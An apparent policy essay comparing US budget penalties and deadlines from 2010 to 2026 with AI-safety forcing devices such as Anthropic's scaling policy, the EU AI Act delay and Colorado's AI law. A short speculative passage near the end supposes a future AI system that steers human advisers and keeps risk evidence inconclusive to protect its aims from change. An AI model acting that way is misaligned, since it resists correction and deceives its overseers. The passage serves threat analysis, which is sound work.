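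Louk and Gamage accept that a party that prefers the default can block a new budget. They argue that minorities can already do this in other areas of law, and that politicians will usually replace the default because they want to claim credit. They cite the 2013 agreement between Murray and Ryan. The later agreements of 2015, 2018 and 2019 also fit their prediction.

Those agreements allowed legislators to announce more money for programs voters liked. A long-term deficit deal gives them much less to announce because it consists mainly of higher taxes and lower benefits. The cuts to mandatory programs, which Congress does not have to revisit every year, are still in force in 2026. Legislators' desire for credit seems most likely to produce a deal when the deal is more popular than the default, and the one the Supercommittee needed probably was not.

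Louk and Gamage also mention, only as a possibility, a default that raises taxes and cuts social spending, which both parties would dislike. Such a default would have come closer than the 2011 penalty to threatening what each party most wanted to protect.

### How proportional cuts reward earlier spending

Expecting automatic cuts can also change how much politicians spend beforehand. In Piguillem and Riboni's model, two parties alternate in power, and each values a different program. The party in office must maintain a fixed share of past spending on both. If the government can no longer afford these commitments, a sequestration cuts both programs by the same percentage. The party in office can therefore benefit its own program by increasing that program's budget before the cuts, which Piguillem and Riboni call dilution.

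For example, suppose two programs each have a budget of 50, but only 80 will be available next year. A proportional cut leaves each with 40. Now suppose the party in office borrows 10 to raise its own program's budget to 60 this year. Repaying the loan leaves 70 for next year, and a proportional cut from budgets of 60 and 50 gives the party's program about 38.2 and its rival's about 31.8. The party's program gains 10 this year and loses only 1.8 next year, while its rival's loses 8.2.

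In Piguillem and Riboni's model, the party in office can also postpone a sequestration by borrowing more. It is more likely to do this when its rival's programs are much larger than its own, because it then has more to gain from changing the proportions between them. As total commitments approach the limit of what the government can ever pay, the party has less room to borrow and becomes more likely to accept the cuts at once. In the version published in 2024, polarization also makes politicians more inclined to favor programs that are hard to cut.

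The results change if the opposition must approve any spending increase. The opposition then has no reason to let the governing party enlarge its own program at the opposition's expense. If neither party can cut existing programs at all, the two parties run up no debt. The opposition also bargains from a stronger position if its programs are already large, because they continue when talks fail.

The model does not fit the Supercommittee, which had to choose between a deal and a penalty that Congress had already written. The 2011 law also set fixed dollar amounts for the cuts to defense and nondefense spending, the parties' main priorities, so extra defense spending could not shift any of the cuts onto domestic agencies. Within each half, though, a program with a larger budget would still keep more money after a uniform cut.

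The model helps more in explaining the effect of the exemptions. Social Security and Medicaid strengthened the Democrats' position in 2011, just as large existing programs strengthen the opposition's in the model.

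## Later budget penalties and deadlines, 2010 to 2026

The 2011 penalty was delayed, open to repeal, and easier for some legislators to accept than a deal. Because the penalty had all three weaknesses, the Supercommittee alone cannot show which mattered most. Congress has used other budget penalties and deadlines since 2010 that provide useful comparisons. One withheld legislators' own pay, some took effect quickly, and two committees faced no penalty.

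### The pay-as-you-go cuts

In February 2010 Congress revived the offset rule of 1990 in a law that also raised the debt limit to $14.3 trillion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010*. The stated aim, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation* (2025), was to "enforce a rule of budget neutrality on new revenue and direct spending legislation." (Direct spending is another name for mandatory spending.)

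OMB keeps two running totals, called scorecards. One spreads the estimated cost of new laws evenly over five years and the other over ten. If Congress passes laws that add $10 billion to deficits over five years and $40 billion over ten, OMB records $2 billion a year on the five-year scorecard and $4 billion a year on the ten-year one. If either scorecard shows a cost for the current budget year when a session of Congress ends, the President has 14 working days to order cuts in mandatory programs, which must cover the larger of the two figures. Social Security and many programs for people with low incomes are exempt, Medicare can be cut by at most 4 percent, and taxes do not change.

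This penalty would take effect much sooner than the one in 2011, but no president has ordered it. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) counts 82 laws from 2010 through 2025 that kept some or all of their effects off the scorecards, and another five that set the existing balances to zero. Together they removed about $17 trillion from the ten-year scorecard. The largest exclusion, $3.9 trillion, was for the American Taxpayer Relief Act, which also delayed the Supercommittee's cuts by two months.

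Setting the balances to zero was a minor matter at first, and in 2018 Congress even erased $55 billion in recorded savings. The amounts grew after the pandemic relief law of 2021, which left a $371 billion cost on the scorecard for fiscal 2022, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. Congress moved that cost to 2023, doubling that year's balance to $742 billion, then postponed it again and erased it in December 2024.

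The tax and spending law of July 2025 would have triggered even larger cuts. *CBO's Estimates of the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Effects of Public Law 119-21* (2025), a letter from the Congressional Budget Office to senior Democrats, put the required cut for fiscal 2026 at $415 billion. A 4 percent cut to Medicare would have supplied $45 billion of that. Eliminating all funding for the other programs open to cuts would have supplied only about $120 billion more, leaving a shortfall of $250 billion.

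The Office of Management and Budget's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) put the year-end figure even higher, at $529 billion a year on the five-year scorecard, partly because it covered a later year than CBO's estimate. The report then subtracted the whole amount because a funding law signed on November 12, 2025, had set both scorecards to zero.

The administration also disputed that the tax law cost anything. In the same report, the Office of Management and Budget argued for a baseline that assumed Congress would extend the expiring 2017 tax cuts. By that measure, the law would save $1.4 trillion. The Supercommittee had faced a similar disagreement over the Bush tax cuts. But the pay-as-you-go act specifies its own baseline, so the administration's argument could not have stopped the automatic cuts, and Congress had to cancel them.

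Canceling these automatic cuts usually takes 60 votes in the Senate, which should give the minority party some leverage. Democrats opposed the 2025 tax law and could have tried to preserve its penalty, but that would have cut Medicare, which they wanted to protect, and left the tax cuts in place. Republicans who opposed the 2021 relief law had a similar problem. Keeping its penalty would have cut Medicare payments and farm support, which they wanted to protect, without reversing the law.

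This also helps explain why Congress canceled the pay-as-you-go cuts so easily but let the Supercommittee's cuts begin in 2013. No group with enough votes to block a cancellation wanted the pay-as-you-go cuts.

GAO's Susan Irving told the Senate in 2011 that budget rules work better at enforcing agreements than at forcing lawmakers to reach them. The record is some evidence against her view but does not refute it, because the 2010 act, unlike the 1990 rules, had no existing bargain to protect. It enforced a general principle that later majorities of both parties set aside whenever it blocked something they wanted.

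### Withholding legislators' pay

In early 2013 House Republicans agreed to suspend the debt limit until May. In return they wanted the Democratic Senate to pass a budget resolution, which sets out Congress's plan for total spending and revenue but does not become law. The Senate had not passed one since 2009.

The No Budget, No Pay Act of 2013, which Obama signed on February 4, gave each chamber until April 15 to pass a budget. If a chamber missed the deadline, its payroll office would hold members' salaries in escrow from the next day. Members would receive the money when their chamber passed a budget or when that Congress ended in January 2015, whichever came first, so the longest possible wait was about twenty months. Congress could not take the money away, because the 27th Amendment prevents changes to legislators' pay from taking effect before the next House election.

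Both chambers met the deadline. The House passed its budget on March 21, and the Senate passed a different one two days later, by 50 votes to 49. The act required each chamber to agree only to its own resolution (Senate Republican Policy Committee, 2013). Only the Senate's plan raised taxes. The chambers did not begin formal talks on a common budget until after a government shutdown that October.

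The threat may have hurried the Senate, although Democrats might have passed a budget that year without it. They could satisfy the act with their own votes, without giving anything to Republicans, so it provides little evidence about whether withholding pay could make two parties compromise. It does suggest that a personal penalty can help bring about a vote when one party can supply the majority.

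### The joint select committees of 2018

The budget law of February 2018 created two more joint committees, each with 16 members and a deadline of November 30. One was to reform the congressional budget process. The other was to find a way to rescue failing multiemployer pension plans, which cover workers at several companies, and the federal agency that insures them. Davis (2018), in *Joint Select Committee on Solvency of Multiemployer Pension Plans*, notes that the two committees had the same structure and almost identical procedures.

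Their rules were much more demanding than those of 2011.

| | Supercommittee, 2011 | Each committee, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes to approve a bill | 7 of 12 members | 5 of 8 Republican appointees and 5 of 8 Democratic appointees |
| Senate votes to take up the bill | Simple majority | 60 |
| Senate amendments and filibuster | Barred | Allowed once the Senate took up the bill |
| Special House procedure | Yes | None |
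| Penalty for failure | Automatic cuts | None |

Even if a 2018 committee approved a bill, the bill was guaranteed only a Senate vote on whether to take it up. As Davis points out, that vote required 60 senators, the same number needed to end debate on an ordinary motion, so the special procedure mostly saved time.

The budget-process committee avoided the subjects that had divided the Supercommittee. Its main proposal was to adopt a budget resolution every two years instead of every year. It also wanted an annual joint hearing on the nation's finances and seats for senior members of the tax and appropriations committees on the Senate Budget Committee. It voted on November 29. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2018), Republicans supported the package 5 to 3, while two Democrats voted for it, two voted against it and four voted "present." (A caption in the official record gives a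 different count, but the list of individual votes beneath it matches the newspaper's.)

The package therefore had seven of 16 votes. It would also have failed under a simple-majority rule, which would have required nine, although some members might have voted differently under that rule.

Nita Lowey, the Democratic co-chair, had helped write the package but was one of the four who voted "present." She said the bill was open to "partisan mischief" on the floor without an agreement between the Senate's leaders on how to debate it. Sheldon Whitehouse, another Democrat who voted "present," thought neither leader had any interest in taking it up that year. David Perdue, a Republican who voted no, said leaders of both parties in both chambers had "gamed" the committee.

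These complaints suggest that the absence of party leaders mattered more than it seemed to in 2011. They also support the decision to ban amendments to the Supercommittee's bill, since Lowey feared amendments that such a ban would have prevented. But procedure cannot explain the whole result. The three Republicans who voted no thought the reforms were too weak, and Michael Bennet, a Democrat who also voted no, wanted the committee to deal with shutdowns and the debt limit.

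Some members had wanted to add penalties for Congress itself. The House Budget Committee's *Legislative History of the Joint Select Committee on Budget and Appropriations Process* (2018) records six amendments of this kind. Perdue proposed a series of deadlines for completing a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the annual funding bills. If Congress missed one, members would lose their recess and their official travel money. Joni Ernst, another Republican, proposed repeated attendance calls in the Senate when it was late with a budget or funding bills. Republicans unanimously supported all six amendments, but no more than one Democrat voted for any of them, so they failed.

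The pension committee never reached a vote. On November 29, its co-chairs, Orrin Hatch and Sherrod Brown, announced that they would miss the deadline but still thought a bipartisan solution was "attainable," the Dayton Daily News reported in *No deal expected from pension panel before deadline* (2018). The plans at risk covered about 1.3 million people. The committee dissolved at the end of the year without a report or a bill, according to *Multiemployer Pension Reform (including the Joint Select Committee)* (2019) by NCCMP, a group that represents multiemployer plans.

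In this case, the outcome without a deal was unpleasant even without a penalty, because the plans were running out of money. But the plans were not going to fail that winter, and waiting turned out well for the Democrats. In March 2021, when they controlled Congress and the presidency, they passed a federal rescue of the plans as part of the pandemic relief law, without any Republican votes. This fits the argument that parties delay a compromise when they hope an election will let them act alone.

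The failure of both 2018 committees casts some doubt on Rob Portman's view that the automatic cuts made the Supercommittee's job harder. Congress set no automatic cuts for those committees and gave one of them a much easier subject, but it still got no bill from either. The comparison is loose because the 2018 committees also had stricter voting rules.

### The 1 percent provision of 2023

In June 2023 the Fiscal Responsibility Act suspended the debt limit and set new spending caps for fiscal 2024 and 2025. The caps allowed more for defense than in 2023 and less for everything else (Congressional Research Service, *The FRA's Discretionary Spending Caps Under a CR*, 2023). The act also included a penalty for late budgets. Congress often starts the fiscal year with a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies funded. If a continuing resolution still funded any account on January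 1, both caps would change to 1 percent below their 2023 levels.

The 1 percent cut would not be shared evenly. According to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB & CBO Release Memos on FY 2024 Discretionary Spending Limits*, the fiscal 2024 defense cap would fall 4 percent, from about $886 billion to $850 billion, while the nondefense cap would rise 5 percent, from about $704 billion to $736 billion. A summary from the Office of Rep. Escobar, a Texas Democrat, described the provision as an incentive for bipartisan work, but it gave supporters of defense spending a stronger reason to finish on time than it gave supporters of domestic spending. Congress would still have to pass the funding before domestic agencies gained any money.

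A continuing resolution was in force on January 1, 2024, so the caps changed, but no agency would lose money unless Congress failed to pass full-year funding by April 30. In March the Congressional Budget Office (2024) found that defense funding was $11 billion over the new cap, which would require a cut of about 1 percent. Congress finished the last funding bills on March 23, nearly six months into the fiscal year, and the original caps returned.

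Congress was late again the next year, and in March 2025 it gave up on the regular bills and passed a continuing resolution for the rest of the fiscal year. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget had noted in connection with the 2024 caps that OMB would reportedly treat such a law as full-year funding. Congress thus avoided the cut in 2025 as well by passing a longer extension, although the Congressional Research Service's *The Fiscal Responsibility Act (FRA) in FY2024* (2024) describes the provision as an incentive to pass regular appropriations instead of relying on short-term extensions.

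The threat of a 1 percent cut may have helped in 2024, but agencies would also have started closing in March if Congress had not acted, and that threat was larger and came sooner.

### The shutdowns of 2025 and 2026

A government shutdown begins as soon as funding expires, so shutdowns are close to a test of what would have happened in 2011 if the penalty had taken effect right at the deadline.

Funding expired on October 1, 2025. Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency, but they needed 60 votes in the Senate to pass a continuing resolution. Most Democrats refused to support one unless Congress extended extra subsidies for private health insurance, which were due to expire at the end of the year. The shutdown lasted 43 days, longer than any before it.

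A penalty that starts immediately can still take weeks to work, because each side hopes the other will give in first. Suppose conceding would do a party 4 units of harm and each week of the shutdown does it 1 unit. Waiting another week adds 1 unit of harm for a chance to avoid 4, so the party waits whenever it thinks the other side has more than a 25 percent chance of conceding that week. Both parties can believe this about each other at the same time.

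The damage also grew as the shutdown continued. Federal employees missed more paychecks, food stamp payments stalled in November, and the Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to reduce flights two days before the decisive Senate vote. Disruptions to air travel had prompted Congress to act in 2013, but the timing does not prove that the flight reductions prompted this vote. Members of Congress continued to receive their salaries throughout the shutdown.

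Eight members of the Senate Democratic caucus eventually voted with Republicans in exchange for a promised Senate vote on extending the insurance subsidies, and the shutdown ended on November 12. The extension failed in December. The shutdown had forced one side to concede but did not settle the dispute that caused it. The law that reopened the government also canceled a second penalty, the pay-as-you-go cuts, by setting the scorecards to zero.

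The November law funded some departments for the full year and the others only until January 30, 2026. A dispute over immigration enforcement then caused a partial shutdown from January 31 to February 3, and a longer one, limited to the Department of Homeland Security, that began on February 14. The immigration agencies already had a large amount of money from the 2025 tax and spending law. The lapse therefore had an effect similar to that of the 2011 exemptions, putting less pressure on the disputed operations than on other parts of the department, such as airport security.

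### Proposals for another fiscal commission

Recent proposals for fiscal commissions would guarantee a vote but would not add a penalty for failure. The best known is the Fiscal Commission Act, which the House Budget Committee approved in January 2024 but the full House never voted on. It would create a commission of twelve voting legislators and four nonvoting outside experts, and Congress would consider the commission's plan under expedited procedures. If the commission failed to agree, or Congress rejected its plan, existing law would continue.

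This resembles the Simpson-Bowles commission with a stronger promise of a vote. It would avoid the problem Portman described, but it wouldn't change what ordinarily happens when there is no deal, so both parties could still tolerate waiting.

Even a committee without a penalty is hard to create. In 2018 Pete Sessions, a Texas Republican, proposed a permanent bipartisan debt-reduction committee to the budget-process panel. According to the House Budget Committee, seven of the panel's eight Republicans supported the proposal and seven of its eight Democrats opposed it.

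### Comparing the penalties

| Device | Whom it was supposed to move | Penalty and timing | How it could end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-as-you-go, since 2010 | Majorities that add to deficits | Mandatory cuts within weeks of the session's end | A new law | Congress avoided every cut |
| No Budget, No Pay, 2013 | Each chamber, especially the Senate | Delayed salaries, one day after the deadline | A budget from that chamber | Two separate budgets, on time |
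| Joint committees, 2018 | Committee members | None | – | No bills |
| 1 percent provision, 2024 and 2025 | Congress and the President | New caps on January 1, cuts after April 30 | Full-year funding | Late funding, no cuts |
| Shutdown, 2025 | Both parties | Closed agencies, at once | A funding law | Temporary funding after 43 days |

These cases suggest that the delay before the automatic cuts took effect mattered less than it seemed to in 2011. Congress canceled the pay-as-you-go cuts even though they were due within weeks, and the 2025 shutdown lasted six weeks even though it began at once. An earlier start date might have put more pressure on the Supercommittee, but it probably would not have forced a deal without other changes.

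The chance of repeal looks more important, though it depends on who wants to keep the penalty. Congress had the same formal power to repeal the 2011 cuts and the pay-as-you-go cuts. The 2011 cuts took effect because House Republicans preferred them to the available replacements, but that preference also made the cuts a weak threat to the party. A penalty nobody wants is a stronger threat, but it also gives everyone a reason to cancel it. Congress cannot solve this problem just by choosing a harsher penalty, and the $415 billion cut that CBO described in 2025 was too large to carry out.

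The comparisons also support the explanation that the 2011 penalty threatened the wrong things. The pay-as-you-go cuts spared the tax cuts that triggered them in 2025, and the 1 percent provision raised the limit for domestic programs while lowering it for defense. The salary penalty applied to the legislators who had to act, and they acted on time, but their task was much easier. None of these cases combines a well-aimed penalty with a demand for a large compromise between the parties.

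None of these cases tests the effect of the Republicans' pledge against raising taxes, since none required Republicans to accept higher taxes.

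## Penalties and deadlines in AI policy, 2023 to 2026

Companies and governments have also used fixed dates and penalties to make people act on AI safety. Writers on AI policy do not seem to have compared these devices with the Supercommittee, so any parallel with the budget cases is an inference. But the general idea is familiar in the field. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude AI models, described its safety policy in a February post as "an internal forcing function."

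Five questions help compare these cases: whom the penalty hurts, how soon it arrives, who can cancel it, whether anyone prefers it to a deal, and whether the penalty itself makes people safer. The last question has a parallel in 2011, when the automatic cuts reduced the deficit and so made the committee's failure easier to accept.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for preventing AI models from directly causing catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic (2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each matching dangerous capabilities with required safeguards. A model reached ASL-3, for example, if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone. The company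 had to have protections against theft by criminals and terrorists in place before training such a model, and could release it only if experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

If Anthropic's models advanced faster than its safeguards, the company would pause training or delay release until the safeguards caught up. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy.

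Anthropic's policy was supposed to trigger a pause before a model became dangerous. The company would test a model each time its effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and it aimed to make the tests sensitive enough to give a warning at about one-sixth of the dangerous level. If danger began at 600 units, for example, the warning would come at 100. If a test at 99 units gave no warning, the next test would come at 396 units, still well below 600.

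If a test triggered a warning before the safeguards were ready, staff would stop training and check whether the test was too conservative. If it was not, training could resume only after the company defined the next safety level and put that level's protections in place.

This penalty would have started immediately and hurt the company that had to act. But Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and its customers would keep their existing models. Anthropic could also cancel the penalty. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another governing body, and the policy allowed for looser rules in an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the second version broadened this exception, which might then apply whenever a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

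Anthropic's policy seems to have worked while its requirements were achievable. The company says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic is judging its own policy here, but it is specific about what the policy changed and admits several failures.

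### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped its general commitment to pause. It gave three main reasons:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. By the time longer studies were finished, more powerful models were available.
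- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the requirements for more advanced models. The research institute RAND had described the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible."

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might become less safe. The policy says this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models," Futurism reported.

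The new policy still commits Anthropic to delays in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in sensitive fields. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it can match them. Neither commitment applies in a close race with a careless competitor, when a delay would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

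For other goals, the company now publishes a "roadmap" and grades its own progress. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic 2026), but the clarification puts no pressure on it to do so.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old commitment, doing so would have hurt the company's reputation more, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter, the director of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned of a "frog-boiling"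 effect, in which a company without firm limits justifies one small step after another.

Some critics also felt misled about how binding Anthropic's commitment had been. They had some reason to, since the company announced in 2023 that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety fell behind.

Williams and Freund still took a fairly positive view, because they thought it better to admit the limits than to leave in place a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They also say the old policy gave the company a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, since doing so could force it to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. Optimistic forecasts had weakened the Gramm-Rudman law in a similar way.

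There is no sign that Anthropic distorted its tests. But two weeks before the change, it decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and acknowledged that the decision took more subjective judgment than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

The biggest difference from 2011 is that Anthropic's competitors would have gained from the penalty without agreeing to anything. A pause by one company makes the world safer only if it removes more risk than it adds by letting less careful developers take the lead. Neither Anthropic nor its critics have shown which effect is larger.

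### The European Union's postponed deadline

The European Union's AI Act came into force on August 1, 2024, but its rules were due to apply in stages. The rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. According to the National Law Review, these systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

The technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late. The European Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems counted as high-risk. Several member states had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*.

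This penalty was aimed at the wrong parties. If the deadline had stood, companies would have had to comply without standards or guidance, while the public bodies and standards writers responsible for the delay would have faced no comparable penalty. The European Commission cited the lack of standards, guidance and authorities as reasons to postpone the rules. The 2011 cuts also fell mostly on people who had no vote on the Supercommittee.

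The Commission first proposed linking the new dates to the standards. Legislators rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Stand-alone systems must now comply by December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. AI in products such as medical devices, toys and machinery has until August 2, 2028. Linking the dates to the standards would have been easier on companies, but anyone able to slow the standards could also have delayed the law, at least until some final date. Fixed dates avoid this problem, but legislators will face the same pressure to postpone if the standards are late again.

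The original deadline did force legislators to agree, but only on a delay. The Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval on June 29, 2026, and the law came into force on July 27, six days before the old rules were due to take effect. In *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the law firm Garrigues described the law's publication as coming "at the very last minute." Congress did much the same in January 2013, when it postponed the automatic cuts by two months.

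The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance with the AI Act harder than expected, and that the changes should not reduce protection. But people applying for jobs or loans must now wait another 16 months for the Act's safeguards, which is difficult to reconcile with that aim. Still, without standards, the rules might have protected applicants less than the original date suggested.

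The same law that postponed some rules also added new bans, including one on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans start on December 2, 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

### Colorado's replaced law

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It covered AI used in important decisions about jobs, health care, education and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations," according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group.

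The law was due to take effect in February 2026, 21 months after Polis signed it. Attempts to amend it in 2025 failed, and legislators moved the date to June 30, 2026. They passed a replacement on May 9, 2026, after two years and three legislative sessions of trying (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Polis signed the replacement five days later, so the original law will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

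The narrower replacement no longer requires companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and it moves away from broad risk assessments. People will still get notices, explanations of unfavorable decisions, a chance to correct mistakes and meaningful human review. These rules are due to start on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

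Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the new law as the result of several years of negotiation. Supporters of regulation wanted to protect consumers, while opponents feared high costs and warned that technology companies might avoid the state.

Supporters of Colorado's original, stricter law could not be sure that refusing a compromise would preserve it. In theory, the approaching date strengthened their position, because the law would take effect if nobody agreed on a replacement, but the legislature had already postponed it once and could do so again. House Republicans were in a stronger position in 2013 because they had enough votes to keep the automatic cuts, while Colorado's consumer advocates could not stop the legislature and governor from replacing the original law.

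### The five questions applied

The table applies the five questions to these three cases. The answers about who might prefer the penalty and how the penalty affects safety are partly judgments.

| Case | Who is hurt | How soon | Who can cancel it | Who might prefer it | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 commitment | Anthropic | At once | Anthropic's board | Competitors | Disputed if others continue |
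| EU high-risk rules | Companies making or using the systems | Two years after the law began | EU legislators | Supporters of prompt regulation | Protective, but less clear without standards |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Companies using AI in important decisions | 21 months after signing | Legislature and governor | Consumer advocates | Protective |

### Automatic halts and automatic permission

Another approach is to require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before training can continue. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends something close to this for the whole industry. Developers of the most capable models would make a "strong argument" that they had contained particular risks. Outside bodies, preferably with authority over all the leading developers, would decide whether each argument was adequate.

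The result would depend heavily on the reversion point, meaning what happened while the two sides disagreed. The default would be a halt if training required an approved safety case, and permission if training could continue until someone proved it dangerous. Current tests often cannot settle whether training is safe, so the choice of default could matter more than the exact standard of safety.

Suppose a developer and a regulator are negotiating over what a safety case must contain. The developer loses 5 units for each month without training. The regulator loses 3 units for each month of training without agreed safeguards, because of the added risk to the public. Either side would take a one-time loss of 12 units if it gave in.

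| If they do not agree | Developer's monthly cost | Regulator's monthly cost | Who has reason to give in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stops | 5 | 0 | Developer, if it expects to wait more than 2.4 months |
| Training continues | 0 | 3 | Regulator, if it expects to wait more than 4 months |

An automatic halt lets the regulator wait without losing anything, and automatic permission does the same for the developer. Paul Van de Water raised this objection in 2011 to a penalty that left out taxes. A regulator that also cared about the benefits of AI would lose something from a long halt, and a developer might worry about accidents, so in practice each would usually lose something by waiting.

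### How a company or an AI system could exploit deadlock

A company that benefits from the reversion point can keep that benefit by preventing an agreement, even if it doesn't win the argument. In the example with automatic permission, each month of deadlock leaves the developer 5 units better off than a halt would, so it could profitably spend up to 5 units per month of delay to hold off a rule that would stop its training.

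One way to do this is to back holdouts, the people whose refusal blocks a deal. On the Supercommittee, six of the twelve members could deny a bill the majority it needed. Under the stricter rules of the 2018 committees, four of the eight members appointed by either party could block a bill. A company could support holdouts with campaign contributions, friendly research or a threat to move its business elsewhere.

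The holdouts could be sincere. A company that wanted no new rules could support activists who considered every proposed rule too weak, since their opposition would also help block a compromise. In 2011, activists on the left and right wanted the Supercommittee to fail for opposite reasons.

If deadlock triggered an automatic halt, the likely beneficiary would be a competitor not covered by the rule, perhaps in another country. It could support officials who found every safety case inadequate, then catch up during the halt. There is no evidence that any company did this in the EU or Colorado, where many participants had ordinary reasons to want a delay.

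A future AI system might also exploit deadlock, though this is speculative. If it had aims of its own, it would benefit from automatic permission for further training that advanced them, but it might prefer a halt if training threatened to change them. It could influence the people involved through its advice and analysis, without holding any formal power.

The choice between automatic permission and an automatic halt might also affect the evidence. Anthropic warns in its 2026 policy that AI systems may one day do much of the research behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the results. Under automatic permission, a dangerous system could keep its training going just by keeping the evidence inconclusive. Under an automatic halt, it would have to produce a convincing false case that it was safe, which should usually be harder.

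### The argument for forcing devices

Supporters of deadlines and penalties can point out that AI policy already has a default outcome when legislators fail to agree. Where no law requires a pause, companies can keep training models during negotiations, so setting no penalty favors those who want to continue. Delay may also do more harm as models become more capable. Anthropic has said that government action on safety stayed slow during three years of rapid AI progress.

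A threatened penalty can also be useful before it takes effect. Anthropic built stronger safeguards partly because its policy required them, and it did so without a long pause. Its policy also influenced others. According to Williams and Freund, 11 more companies adopted similar frameworks, which later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Colorado's deadline lost most of its force, but it kept legislators working on the subject, and the replacement still gives people several new rights. The budget deals of 1987 and 1990 likewise came as automatic cuts approached.

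The best argument for an AI halt is that it could reduce the danger even if negotiations failed. The 2011 cuts reduced the deficit only by taking money from useful public services. A halt to risky training would also have drawbacks, such as slower medical and scientific progress, but it would directly stop the activity that caused concern.

Anthropic objected mainly to pausing alone, and that objection does not apply in the same way to a halt covering every leading developer. Williams and Freund argue that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

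A shared halt would still need governments willing to keep it in force. The longer it lasted, the more companies would lose and the harder they would probably lobby to end it. Governments would also have to detect secret training and persuade other countries to join, because a company outside the halt could gain more by continuing if all its main competitors had stopped.
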